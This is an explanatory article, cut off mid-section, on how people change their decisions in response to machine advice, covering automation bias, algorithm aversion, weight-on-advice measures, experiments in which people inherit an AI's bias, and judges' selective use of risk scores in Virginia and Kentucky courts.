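# How people change their decisions in response to machine advice, and the bias that can result

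## What the feedback loop is and how reliance on machines is measured

Judges, doctors, child-protection workers and recruiters often see a statistical model's prediction before making the final decision themselves. Over months or years, their own judgement may shift towards or away from the model's. Organisations often train models on records of past human decisions, so these shifts can affect the next model's predictions. This cycle is called a feedback loop. Research on parts of this loop dates back to 1970s work on the psychology of judgement and 1990s studies of cockpit automation.

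### A recruiter's shortlist

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who suit a vacancy. Since 2023, each search has started with a list of 100 candidates, which a model ranks by how well the text of the CV matches the text of the job posting. Recruiters can work through the list or skip it. Either way, they then run their own searches and typically contact 15 to 25 people. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, followed 58,765 of these jobs over 27 months.

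In this loop, the model influences recruiters by putting some CVs near the top of the list, where they get a look they might not otherwise have had. Recruiters also influence the model, because Jobindex trained it on whether candidates answered recruiters' messages with interest or a refusal, and those answers come only from people whom a recruiter had already picked. Until September 2021 recruiters could also see names and photos in the search results, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model absorbed some old preferences from that period.

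The selection ratio is the rate at which women in the database are selected divided by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted the candidates at the top of the model's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when they looked at it first. Selection was therefore closest to parity when recruiters had seen the model's more lopsided list, which is weak evidence against the idea that they simply pick up the model's bias. The evidence is weak because recruiters chose job by job whether to open the list, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy, so the two sets of jobs may differ in ways unrelated to the model. Jobindex also never retrained the model during the 27 months, so only the first half of the loop, from model to recruiter, was operating.

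### Disparity and bias, advice and requests

The Jobindex ratios measure a disparity, which is a difference in decisions between groups. Bias here means a systematic error in one direction, and identifying a gap as an error requires some standard for the right decision. The ratios above compare women and men across all searchable CVs, so part of the gap could come from which trades had more vacancies. Gaps remain when Kaya and Bogers compare only CVs within one occupation: the ratio is 0.59 for electricians, and 0.73 in childcare, where women hold 64% of the CVs. These gaps are harder to explain innocently, but they do not establish error, because Jobindex does not learn whom the employers hired or who would have done the job well. A model can also be biased without producing a disparity, for example if it overstates every defendant's risk by ten points.

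Machine advice is a prediction, score or recommendation about a case that a person is already considering. The person may reject the advice. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) studied a standard example in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*. They gave laypeople short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. Participants answered, saw the prediction of a program that was right 68% of the time, and answered again.

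A machine request asks the person to act or decide: an alert, a case that the system hands over, a box that wants approval. Here the machine helps to determine which cases the person looks at in the first place, and the absence of a prompt starts to look like an all-clear. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA from the 1990s, tested this on 80 students flying a simulated aircraft. Half of them had a monitoring aid that prompted them when a gauge or a map position needed a response. Out of 100 events the aid stayed silent on six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average; students without it missed 0.18. Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. The aid removed many scattered mistakes and added a few in exactly the places where it failed. (It also told students which button to press, so it mixed requests with advice,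 as many real systems do.)

### One decision or a lasting change

When a recruiter contacts a candidate because a model listed her, the model has changed one decision. If, after a year of using such lists, the recruiter searches differently even with the list switched off, the recruiter's judgement has changed too. Only this lasting change can spread to cases where the model wasn't used.

To tell whether people have inherited an AI's bias or are only following its advice, researchers can test them again without the advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants classify 60 fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 more with no help. Errors in the assisted phase could come from following the advice, but if the same errors persist in the unassisted phase, participants have inherited the bias. A related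 test looks at the answers people give before they see each piece of advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) used this test and reports that people who constantly saw an algorithm's risk assessments came to imitate its past predictions in their own first answers.

The distinction is much harder to draw outside the laboratory. At Jobindex, the ratio for recruiters who used the list rose over the 27 months, and the only explanation Kaya and Bogers could offer was that recruiters had learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio among the model's own top candidates also rose, although the model hadn't changed, so the pool of CVs was probably changing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence written for governments, describes the same difficulty for AI in general. Researchers have little long-term data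 that would let them tell short-term adaptation from longer-lasting change. Where such data exist, it helps to distinguish habituation effects, which are changes in how people handle assistance after long exposure, from skilling effects, which appear once the assistance is gone.

### Where the main terms come from

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The idea came from aviation research, where Skitka and Kathleen Mosier of NASA Ames used the term for two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it, as with the six silent events. A commission error is following a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In the same simulation, the aid gave six directives that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always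 right and that the aid could be wrong, but still followed an average of 3.92 of the six.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement, often after seeing the machine err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done. Only some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Across the studies, people who had watched the model perform chose it less often, even when they had just seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.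 The effect is not universal. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) discusses it alongside algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic advice that other experiments have found under some conditions.

Anchoring is an older concept than both and is not specific to machines. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used the word for estimates that stay too close to a starting value. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for groups that started from 10 and 45 for groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

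A risk score on the screen can act as an anchor, like the wheel, if it appears before the person has thought about the case. But the wheel was random and a decent model is informative, so some movement towards its score is sensible. When people answer first and see advice afterwards, their own answer may become the anchor. That would fit an older finding, summarised in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), that people revise their estimates after advice from other humans but stay too close to where they began.

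The concept of appropriate reliance, the standard for judging these failures, comes from engineering psychology. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, from disuse, which is rejecting its capabilities. A person relies appropriately by following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Both parts are necessary because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, someone who rejects all advice avoids being misled but gains nothing from having an adviser.

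Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the word "over-reliance" can imply a cause for the behaviour it describes. It encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. Too much trust in the machine is only one of several reasons a person may miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

### Measuring how far people move

For that reason most researchers measure reliance by what people do and leave stated trust aside. The usual set-up is the judge-advisor framework: a "judge" gives an initial answer, receives advice, and gives a final answer. For yes-or-no questions researchers can count the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people abandon their initial answer for the machine's. For numerical estimates they use the weight on advice:

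weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40%, a model's estimate is 60%, and the doctor settles on 50%. The weight given to the model's advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the model, and 1 means the doctor adopted its figure. A negative weight means the doctor moved away from the advice. When the first estimate already equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

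The measure has two limitations that matter for feedback loops. First, it does not show whether moving toward the advice improved the estimate. If the patient's true risk was 60%, the doctor halved the error from 20 points to 10; if it was 45%, the estimate went from 5 points too low to 5 points too high. Second, the formula treats the initial estimate as the doctor's own, even if the model's past advice has shaped it. Suppose that after a year with the model the same doctor starts at 55 for a similar patient, sees 60, and settles on 57. The weight has dropped to 0.4, which looks like growing independence, but the final estimate is closer to the model's than before. The kind of imitation reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* would produce this pattern.

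People's behaviour also doesn't show why they follow advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a judge who has private reasons to think a defendant is safe but follows a recommendation to jail for fear of the repercussions of overruling it. The judge relies heavily on the recommendation even though it has not changed the judge's belief. The bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gives this some support. Paying participants to follow the advice made them more responsive to it, but paying them for correct predictions or showing them the true outcome after each case did not.

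### How accurate an advised person is

Whether advice makes people right more often is a separate matter, and for yes-or-no decisions there is a simple formula for it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, derived it while comparing machine advice with a scheme that collects human and model judgements independently. Let *h* be the share of cases that the person gets right alone and *m* the share that the model gets right. Let *g* be the rate at which the person takes good advice after a wrong first answer, and *b* the rate at which the person takes bad advice after a right one. If the two make their errors independently, and the person never abandons an answer with which the model agrees, then:

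accuracy = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *g*

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a model 80%. The person switches to the model's answer in 60% of the cases where only the model is right, and in 40% of the cases where only the person's first answer is right.

- Both are right from the start in 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of cases.
- The person is right, the model is wrong, and the person holds firm in 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.084.
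- The person starts out wrong and accepts the model's correction in 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144.

The total is 0.788, which is almost nine points better than the person alone but still worse than the model alone. Compared with always following the model, the person gains the 8.4% of cases in which an override is correct and loses the 9.6% (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4) in which the person rejects good advice. To match the model, the person would have to reduce the acceptance of bad advice from 40% to about 31%, or raise the acceptance of good advice from 60% to 65%.

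Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When the model disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time. With those rates, accuracy in the example falls to about 75%. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the ability to tell good advice from bad and the general willingness to take advice. On its standard measure of that ability, where 0 is guessing, the imaginary person scores about 0.5 and the pooled rates give about 0.4. The real participants were only slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, and differed from the imaginary person mostly in being less willing to take advice.

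The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful than the rest of the formula, particularly in a feedback loop. Someone who has picked up a model's habits will tend to make the same mistakes, and then has no correct first answer to keep when the model is wrong. Suppose the person is still right 70% of the time and the model 80%, but the person shares every one of the model's mistakes. Both are then right in 70% of cases, and the model can correct the person in only 10%. The person accepts six of those ten percentage points. Accuracy falls from 78.8% to 76%, although neither is less accurate alone, and the person never has a chance to override the model correctly.

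### Three views of the loop

Researchers disagree about how this cycle usually affects human judgement. One view is that people learn the machine's bias through repeated exposure to skewed output and carry it into cases where they have no advice. Another is that people create the bias by following the machine for some cases or groups and overriding it for others, so that even a sound model can lead to skewed decisions. A third is that people correct the machine and learn from it, because they have information about the case that the model lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines this possibility among college advisers working with an algorithm.

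Much of the disagreement is about whether reliance grows with months of use, fades, or corrects itself once people have seen enough mistakes. Some of it is about whether people stay alert when the machine sets the timing of their decisions, and whether they can notice a consistent skew in advice that looks reasonable one case at a time. A change in human judgement completes the feedback loop only if organisations then train models on the resulting decisions, which Jobindex did not do during the 27 months of measurement.

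## The view that people learn the machine's bias

Someone who works with a model for months sees thousands of its answers. If those answers are biased in one direction, the person may start to lean the same way, even without advice.

One reason to expect it is that a model's answers are usually steadier than a colleague's. Suppose a colleague and a model both overestimate patients' risk by 5 points on average. The colleague's errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model's with one of 5. Over 16 cases, the colleague's average error has a standard error of 20/√16 = 5 points, so a lean of 5 points could easily be chance. For the model the standard error is 1.25 points, and the same lean stands out clearly. (A doctor sees only how far the advice differs from their own estimates, which blurs both comparisons, but the model's lean is still the easier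 one to pick up.)

Learning a machine's bias can also be reasonable. If a doctor's estimates keep coming out below those of a model that seems better at the task, the doctor can sensibly conclude that their own estimates are too low and raise them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, call this "perfectly rational" for people who think the AI is superior. Adjusting this way makes people more accurate when the model is accurate, but unless they find out the right answers, they have little way of telling whether they are becoming more accurate or learning a bias.

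### From people to a network and back

Glickman and Sharot's experiments, with 1,401 participants, are the main evidence for this view. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a scale of 50 images morphing from sad to happy. Each array was matched by another with faces at the opposite positions on the scale, so exactly half the arrays were more sad, and an unbiased person would answer "more sad" about half the time. Participants did so 53% of the time. Most of the excess came from the first block of trials (57%, against 52% afterwards), so people were already correcting themselves.

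The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and gave it 300 new arrays, again half more sad and half more happy. It classified 65% of them as more sad. The same network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the network's design did not cause the bias.

The participants' 3-point lean toward "sad" grew to 15 points in the network because their answers were noisy. Training pushes a network to match as many labels as possible, which means choosing the likelier label for each array. Suppose the labels have nothing to do with the faces, and 53% of them are "sad". A network that outputs "sad" every time matches 53% of the labels, while one that outputs "sad" at random on 53% of arrays matches only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%. The best strategy is therefore to label every array "sad", which turns a 3-point lean into a 50-point lean. Glickman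 and Sharot's network did this when they trained it on such labels. When they used correct labels and switched just 3% of them, the faces nearly always determined the label, and the network's bias stayed at 3 points. The participants' answers fell between these two cases. They were right only 63% of the time, so for many arrays the two labels were almost equally likely, and a small lean was enough to make "sad" the likelier one.

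A new group of 50 people then worked with this network. They first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. Their initial answers, which would show any inherited bias, rose from 50.7% sad in the first block to 61.4% in the last, so by the end they had taken on most of the network's bias.

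Simple copying cannot explain this, because participants judged each array before seeing the network's answer. But participants who had learned that the network usually answers "sad" could have given that answer first to avoid a disagreement, without seeing the faces any differently. The network was present throughout, so the experiment can't rule this out. It also stopped after one pass from people to network and back to people, without training a second network on the shifted answers.

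### Human advisers and false labels

People might drift towards any partner who keeps disagreeing with them, so Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with humans in place of the network. Fifty people studied 100 arrays along with earlier participants' answers and then judged ten new arrays. They called 54.8% of them sad, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original 53%, so they had not amplified the bias as the network had. Another 50 people then received these answers as advice. Their own first answers hardly changed, from 50.6% sad at baseline to 51.5% with advice, and showed no trend over time.

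The two chains differed in the answers participants saw and in what they believed about the source. To separate these effects, the researchers told one further group that the network's answers came from a person, and another that people's answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Average rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline | Answers changed after a disagreement |
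|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (could be chance) | 11% |

Willingness to switch depended mostly on the label. When people thought an answer came from an AI, they switched to it in about a third of disagreements, whether an AI or other people had produced it. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the answers themselves. People learned even the slight bias in other people's answers when those answers were labelled as an AI's, and by the last block that group was calling 54.6% of arrays sad. This fits the argument that people learn more from a source they consider superior.

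The evidence on consistency is less clear. The network's answers were more consistent than people's, but they were also about three times as biased (15 points against roughly 5). The faces experiment therefore cannot show how much of the extra learning came from the network's consistency and how much from its larger bias.

### Biased, noisy and accurate algorithms

The next experiment separated bias from ordinary inaccuracy. The 120 participants watched a cloud of 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they did 30 with each of three algorithms, in varying order. One algorithm was always right, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one was off by about the same amount but in both directions, so its errors roughly cancelled out. On each trial with an algorithm, participants gave their own estimate and then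 decided how much weight the algorithm should get in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's estimate only after making both decisions.

With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates averaged 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at baseline, 1.3 with the accurate algorithm and 1.2 with the noisy one. The noisy algorithm's errors were as large as the biased one's but had no consistent direction, and it produced no detectable bias in participants' estimates, as one would expect if people learn the systematic part of what they see. The accurate algorithm cut participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's.

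These effects are modest, since the biased algorithm was off by 25 points and shifted people by about two. In a follow-up, 50 people spent five blocks with the biased algorithm alone and picked up 5 points of bias on average, and the bias grew with exposure, by about one point per block. Yet in the main experiment, people's average error with the biased algorithm was 14.7 points, no worse than when they worked alone. The algorithms were simple programs with fixed error patterns, and few organisations would keep using a model that was 25 points too high on average. A subtler bias would give people less to learn, though it might give them less reason to distrust the source.

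Participants were poor judges of how much the algorithms had influenced them. They rated the accurate algorithm as much more influential than the biased one, which they rated about the same as the noisy one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the biased and accurate algorithms had been equally influential. That comparison is loose, since it compares a shift in one direction with a reduction in error. But participants also rated the biased and noisy algorithms as similarly influential when only the biased one had shifted their estimates.

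### Pictures of financial managers

Judgments about faces and dots have right answers, so bias is easy to measure, but the tasks are far from ordinary life. Glickman and Sharot's third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes images from text descriptions. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44% of financial managers.

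Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times. Half of the 100 participants then looked at sets of the AI-generated images for 1.5 seconds each, while the other half looked at fractals. Then everyone repeated the task. Participants who had seen the AI images chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The fractal group went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

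The result extends the argument to people who never ask for advice and only glance at a model's output, as they might on social media. It is weaker than the faces result in other ways. The task has no correct answer, so the change is a larger disparity and only arguably a larger error. The researchers estimate that the difference between the two groups' changes is between 1 and 13 points, so the effect could be trivial or substantial. And because the comparison was with fractals, the experiment can't show that AI images influence people more than photographs with the same mix of people would. AI may simply add scale here, since one program can show the same skewed picture to millions.

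### Errors that remain after the aid is gone

In the faces and dots experiments, the AI was still taking part when the researchers measured people's own judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) measured it after removing the AI. They used the same tissue-sample task as in their later experiments on warnings. Each sample is a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones is diseased, and the other half learned the opposite rule. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells. None of these ten appeared in the first ten trials, so participants had time to get used to good advice.

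The first experiment, with 169 students, tested only whether people would follow the bad advice. Those who received it misclassified 2.2 of the ten samples on average, against 0.7 for students working alone. In the second, 199 online participants went on to classify 25 more samples without help. Those who had used the AI got 35% of the 40%-dark samples wrong while it was advising them and 18% wrong afterwards. People who had never had the AI got 6% and 5% wrong. In the third experiment, with 197 participants, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Another group in that experiment did the task alone first. The researchers had hoped this practice would protect them, but their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the AI began advising them.

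General carelessness is an unlikely cause, because errors on the other clear-cut samples stayed close to zero. Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have stopped checking the samples properly while they had help and needed time to get back into the habit, or they may have learned a new criterion from the AI. If they were only out of practice, their errors should have declined over the unaided trials, but there was no detectable decline in the third experiment. The unaided phase also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never advised on. Former users of the AI put 3.7 out of five of these in the category that its errors favoured, compared with 2.7 for people who had not used it yet. Being out of practice wouldn't obviously push people in that direction, so a learned criterion seems the better explanation.

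The new criterion may just be a shifted threshold. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) suggests this about a later study with the same kind of task. Someone who starts calling samples diseased at 40% dark cells, when the rule is more than 50%, will misclassify the 40% samples and call the evenly split ones diseased, but get all the others right. This is close to what Vicente and Matute observed.

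In the later study, Vicente, Matute, Fregosi and Cabitza tested 86 medical students. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that students who had trained with the biased AI misclassified 26% of the critical samples when they later worked alone, compared with 1% in the control group. They also classified 76% of the evenly split samples in line with the AI's bias, compared with 39% in the control group. They did very slightly better than the control group on the remaining samples, which a shifted threshold could also explain. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues took these figures from the published results but did not rely on the original significance tests, which treated every answer as independent although each student gave many. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its reported statistical significance.

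A threshold shift can also look like useful learning. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students used an AI and then diagnosed cases alone. Some of those cases depended on a criterion that nobody had explained. Students who had received feedback on both their own answer and the AI's for every case later scored 56% on these cases, against 46% to 48% for students who had received only advice, with or without the AI's confidence. But the right answer to all these cases was "positive". On the other cases the feedback group did worse (74% against 78% to 80%), and overall accuracy was nearly the same. The feedback group may have learned the hidden criterion, or may just have become more willing to say "positive".

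Participants in the 2023 experiments varied widely around the averages. In the unaided phase of the third experiment, the mean error rate was 33% with a standard deviation of 38 points, so some participants must have copied most of the AI's errors while many copied few or none. In the first two experiments, people who made more of the AI's errors also rated it as more accurate and helpful, which fits the idea that people learn from a source they think is good. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and someone who agrees with an AI will naturally find it accurate. In the third experiment this correlation disappeared, and 81% of participants said they had spotted mistakes in the advice. People therefore don't seem to need to believe the AI is superior to pick up its errors.

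These studies don't show how long an inherited bias lasts. Vicente and Matute describe an influence "in the long term", but they measured only the next 25 or 40 samples. Glickman and Sharot leave the question open. The tasks were also new to all the participants, and a radiologist with twenty years of practice has a much firmer criterion than someone who learned a rule about coloured cells a few minutes earlier.

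There is little evidence from working professionals. In their work on warnings, Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues of clinicians whose decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. This fits the process this view describes, but the study covers one group of clinicians, and adopting a model's criteria is harmful only if the criteria are bad. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study of physicians, reports in its title that they too struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. If so, experience on the job may not correct an inherited bias quickly.

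### How far to trust the experiments

Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, describes reading hundreds of experimental papers in search of ideas for improving financial decisions. Collins found weak theory, small samples, very little preregistration (publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance) and plenty of room to try different analyses until one works. Fewer than one in ten of the papers had open data, and most authors did not reply to requests for it. Collins doubts that failed replications will ever expose the bad results the way they did in psychology, because rebuilding each study's custom software costs too much. Collins advises readers to shift their beliefs only slightly until independent, preregistered replications agree.

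The experiments on inherited bias do better than this. Glickman and Sharot have published their data, as have Vicente and Matute, who also preregistered the two experiments in which they removed the AI. The tasks are simple enough for another laboratory to rebuild cheaply. Sample size is more of a concern, because most of Glickman and Sharot's groups had 50 people, which is enough to detect the large shift in the faces task but leaves a lot of uncertainty about small effects like the one in the financial-manager task.

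Both teams have repeated their own findings. Glickman and Sharot ran follow-ups of the dots and financial-manager experiments with new participants. Vicente and Matute found inherited errors in two experiments in 2023 and took part in the study of medical students. They then used the same task for three more experiments, in which warnings reduced the effect. These repetitions make a fluke unlikely, but the effect could still depend on something peculiar to each team's task. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* offers some support from different researchers and a different task, since its participants came to imitate an algorithm's past risk assessments in their own first answers. This helps to show that the effect is not confined to coloured cells and sad faces, but it is not the close, independent replication that Collins asks for.

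### Advice that goes against a stereotype

In most of these experiments people started with little or no bias, but they bring gender stereotypes with them. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 782 participants, on what happens when a machine's advice matches or contradicts a stereotype. Participants saw the faces of young White men and women and chose the character traits that fitted their first impression of each. Other people had already rated how strongly each trait goes with stereotypes of men or women. Participants judged 24 faces alone and then 24 with recommendations that they thought came from an AI. In the first two experiments the researchers had composed the recommendations themselves.

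Every group leaned towards the stereotype when choosing on their own. Participants leaned further when the recommendations always matched the stereotype, but gave women the more masculine traits and men the more feminine ones when the recommendations always went against it. In two further experiments, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote short character descriptions around the chosen traits, and the pattern was the same. Neutral descriptions eliminated the stereotype in one of these experiments but not in the other, where GPT-3.5 no longer had to use the exact trait words and participants chose the neutral traits less often.

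The recommendations stayed on the screen while participants chose, so these results are about following advice. Allan and colleagues did not test whether the effect persisted once the advice was gone. Still, people moved in whichever direction the advice pointed, and this reversal is relevant to the learning view because it shows that a machine need not amplify the bias people already have.

Allan and colleagues also report that advice in line with the stereotype had more influence. They measure influence by dividing the gap between participants' choices for men and women by the gap in the recommendations. In the second experiment, the result was 46% for recommendations that matched the stereotype and 29% for those that opposed it. But part of this difference comes from the gap in participants' choices before they received advice. Suppose the recommendations contain a gap of 100 points in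 either direction, participants begin with a gap of 15 points in line with the stereotype, and everyone moves 40% of the way towards the advice. With matching advice they end at 15 + 0.4 × 85 = 49. With opposing advice they end at 15 − 0.4 × 115 = −31. Equal responsiveness therefore produces scores of 49% and 31%, a difference of 18 points, close to the 17 points that the researchers found.

Their data on individual recommendations are harder to explain this way. For women's faces, participants accepted stereotypical and counter-stereotypical trait recommendations equally often. For men's faces, they accepted feminine traits less often than masculine ones. This pattern appeared in all four experiments, so how readily participants followed the machine depended partly on whether they were judging a man's or a woman's face.

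## The view that bias comes from how people choose to use the machine

The second view of the feedback loop is that experienced professionals rely on a model selectively, as people did in the gender-stereotype experiments. They already have aims and habits, so they follow the model when it suits these and override it when it doesn't, rather than absorbing its output as novices absorb advice about coloured cells. Disparities then come from which outputs they follow and which they override.

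Bias can arise this way even if no individual treats two groups differently. Suppose a model recommends release for 100 defendants in each of two counties, and the recommendations are equally good in both. In the first county, 20 of the defendants are Black and 80 are white, and the judge follows 70% of the recommendations for each group. In the second, 60 are Black and 40 are white, and the judge follows 40% for each group. Together, the judges release 38 of the 80 Black defendants (47.5%) and 72 of the 120 white ones (60%). A model trained on these decisions could learn this gap, even though neither judge created it alone.

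### Scores and recommendations

Most of the evidence comes from American courts. A court risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or, before trial, to miss a court date. Many scores come from simple checklists. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, pretrial officers answered yes-or-no questions about a defendant's record, current charge and circumstances, such as whether the defendant had a verified local address. The answers gave a total of 0 to 24 points. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. An officer then described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. Judges could hear the risk level but not the point total.

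The risk level is a prediction, and to turn it into a recommendation, somebody has to choose how much risk is acceptable. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, shows how much can depend on that choice. From June 2011, a Kentucky law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without having to post money, for everyone at low or moderate risk. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature could have kept the same predictions but would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14.

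### Leniency for the young in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies felony sentencing in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s. For certain nonviolent offences, a low score led to a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison. Judges responded to the recommendation. The paper's 2019 version compares defendants just on either side of the cutoff, who should be alike in most other ways. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

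But judges diverted fewer than half of the people who qualified. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of immigration detention that uses Virginia as a comparison, reports that these judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it.

The clearest evidence of how judges used the tool is their treatment of young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tend to get high scores. But judges have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac compared younger and older defendants before and after the tool was introduced, for offences it covered and offences it didn't. The tool raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been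 15 points. Their overrides prevented most of the age disparity that the tool would have caused. Child-protection screeners in Pennsylvania have similarly reduced a racial gap in their model's recommendations.

The published abstract describes the pattern of overrides as "suggestive of alternative objectives". A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high risk score may accept that the risk is high but also care about something else.

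The same discretion looks worse when it comes to race. Among defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the guidelines, Black defendants received sentences about 15% longer than others, while young defendants received sentences about 24% shorter, according to figures in Stevenson and Doleac's online appendix. The racial gap was still about 12.5% after the researchers also accounted for differences between judges and for a second, more detailed estimate of risk.

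Even so, the 2019 version finds no statewide change in the racial gap in sentencing. Black defendants were already receiving harsher sentences before Virginia adopted the tool. The 2019 version cannot rule out a moderate increase in their sentence lengths, and it does find a wider gap in the courts that responded most to the low-risk label. The Virginia results are therefore strong evidence that judges use scores selectively, but weaker evidence that this leaves Black defendants worse off than they would have been without scores.

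The tool also brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In one of Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, where every low-risk defendant avoids incarceration, the incarceration rate drops by 19 points, so the overrides greatly changed the policy's effect. They may have affected the quality of predictions much less, because the score was weak. When one person was later convicted of a new felony and another wasn't, the score ranked the first as riskier only 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers' own model, with many more inputs, reached 59%. Judges who set the score aside therefore lost little information, and they might behave differently with a better one.

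The 2019 draft also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published abstract leaves this out, and the online appendix has no table testing it, so it is safer to treat the decline as a tentative finding.

### Cover for a lenient decision

Judges in Kentucky could already hear a defendant's risk level before the law introduced recommendations, so the effect of a recommendation can be separated from the effect of a prediction. Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. Relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail, from a base of 31%.

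Some of this rise could still be due to the prediction. The law also made officers and judges discuss the risk level, which some had been skipping. Albright corrects for this by using the two cutoffs in the score:

- At the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the label changes and, after the law, so does the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it before the law, and 12.7 points more likely afterwards. The difference is 6.2 points.
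- At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, only the label changes. It was worth 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. If judges who heard the label always reacted to it in the same way, they must have been hearing it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9).
- The law therefore added the label in the other 20% of cases, and Albright subtracts this from the 6.2 points. The label's effect at the upper cutoff lies somewhere between 0 and 8.1 points, so the correction is at most 1.6.

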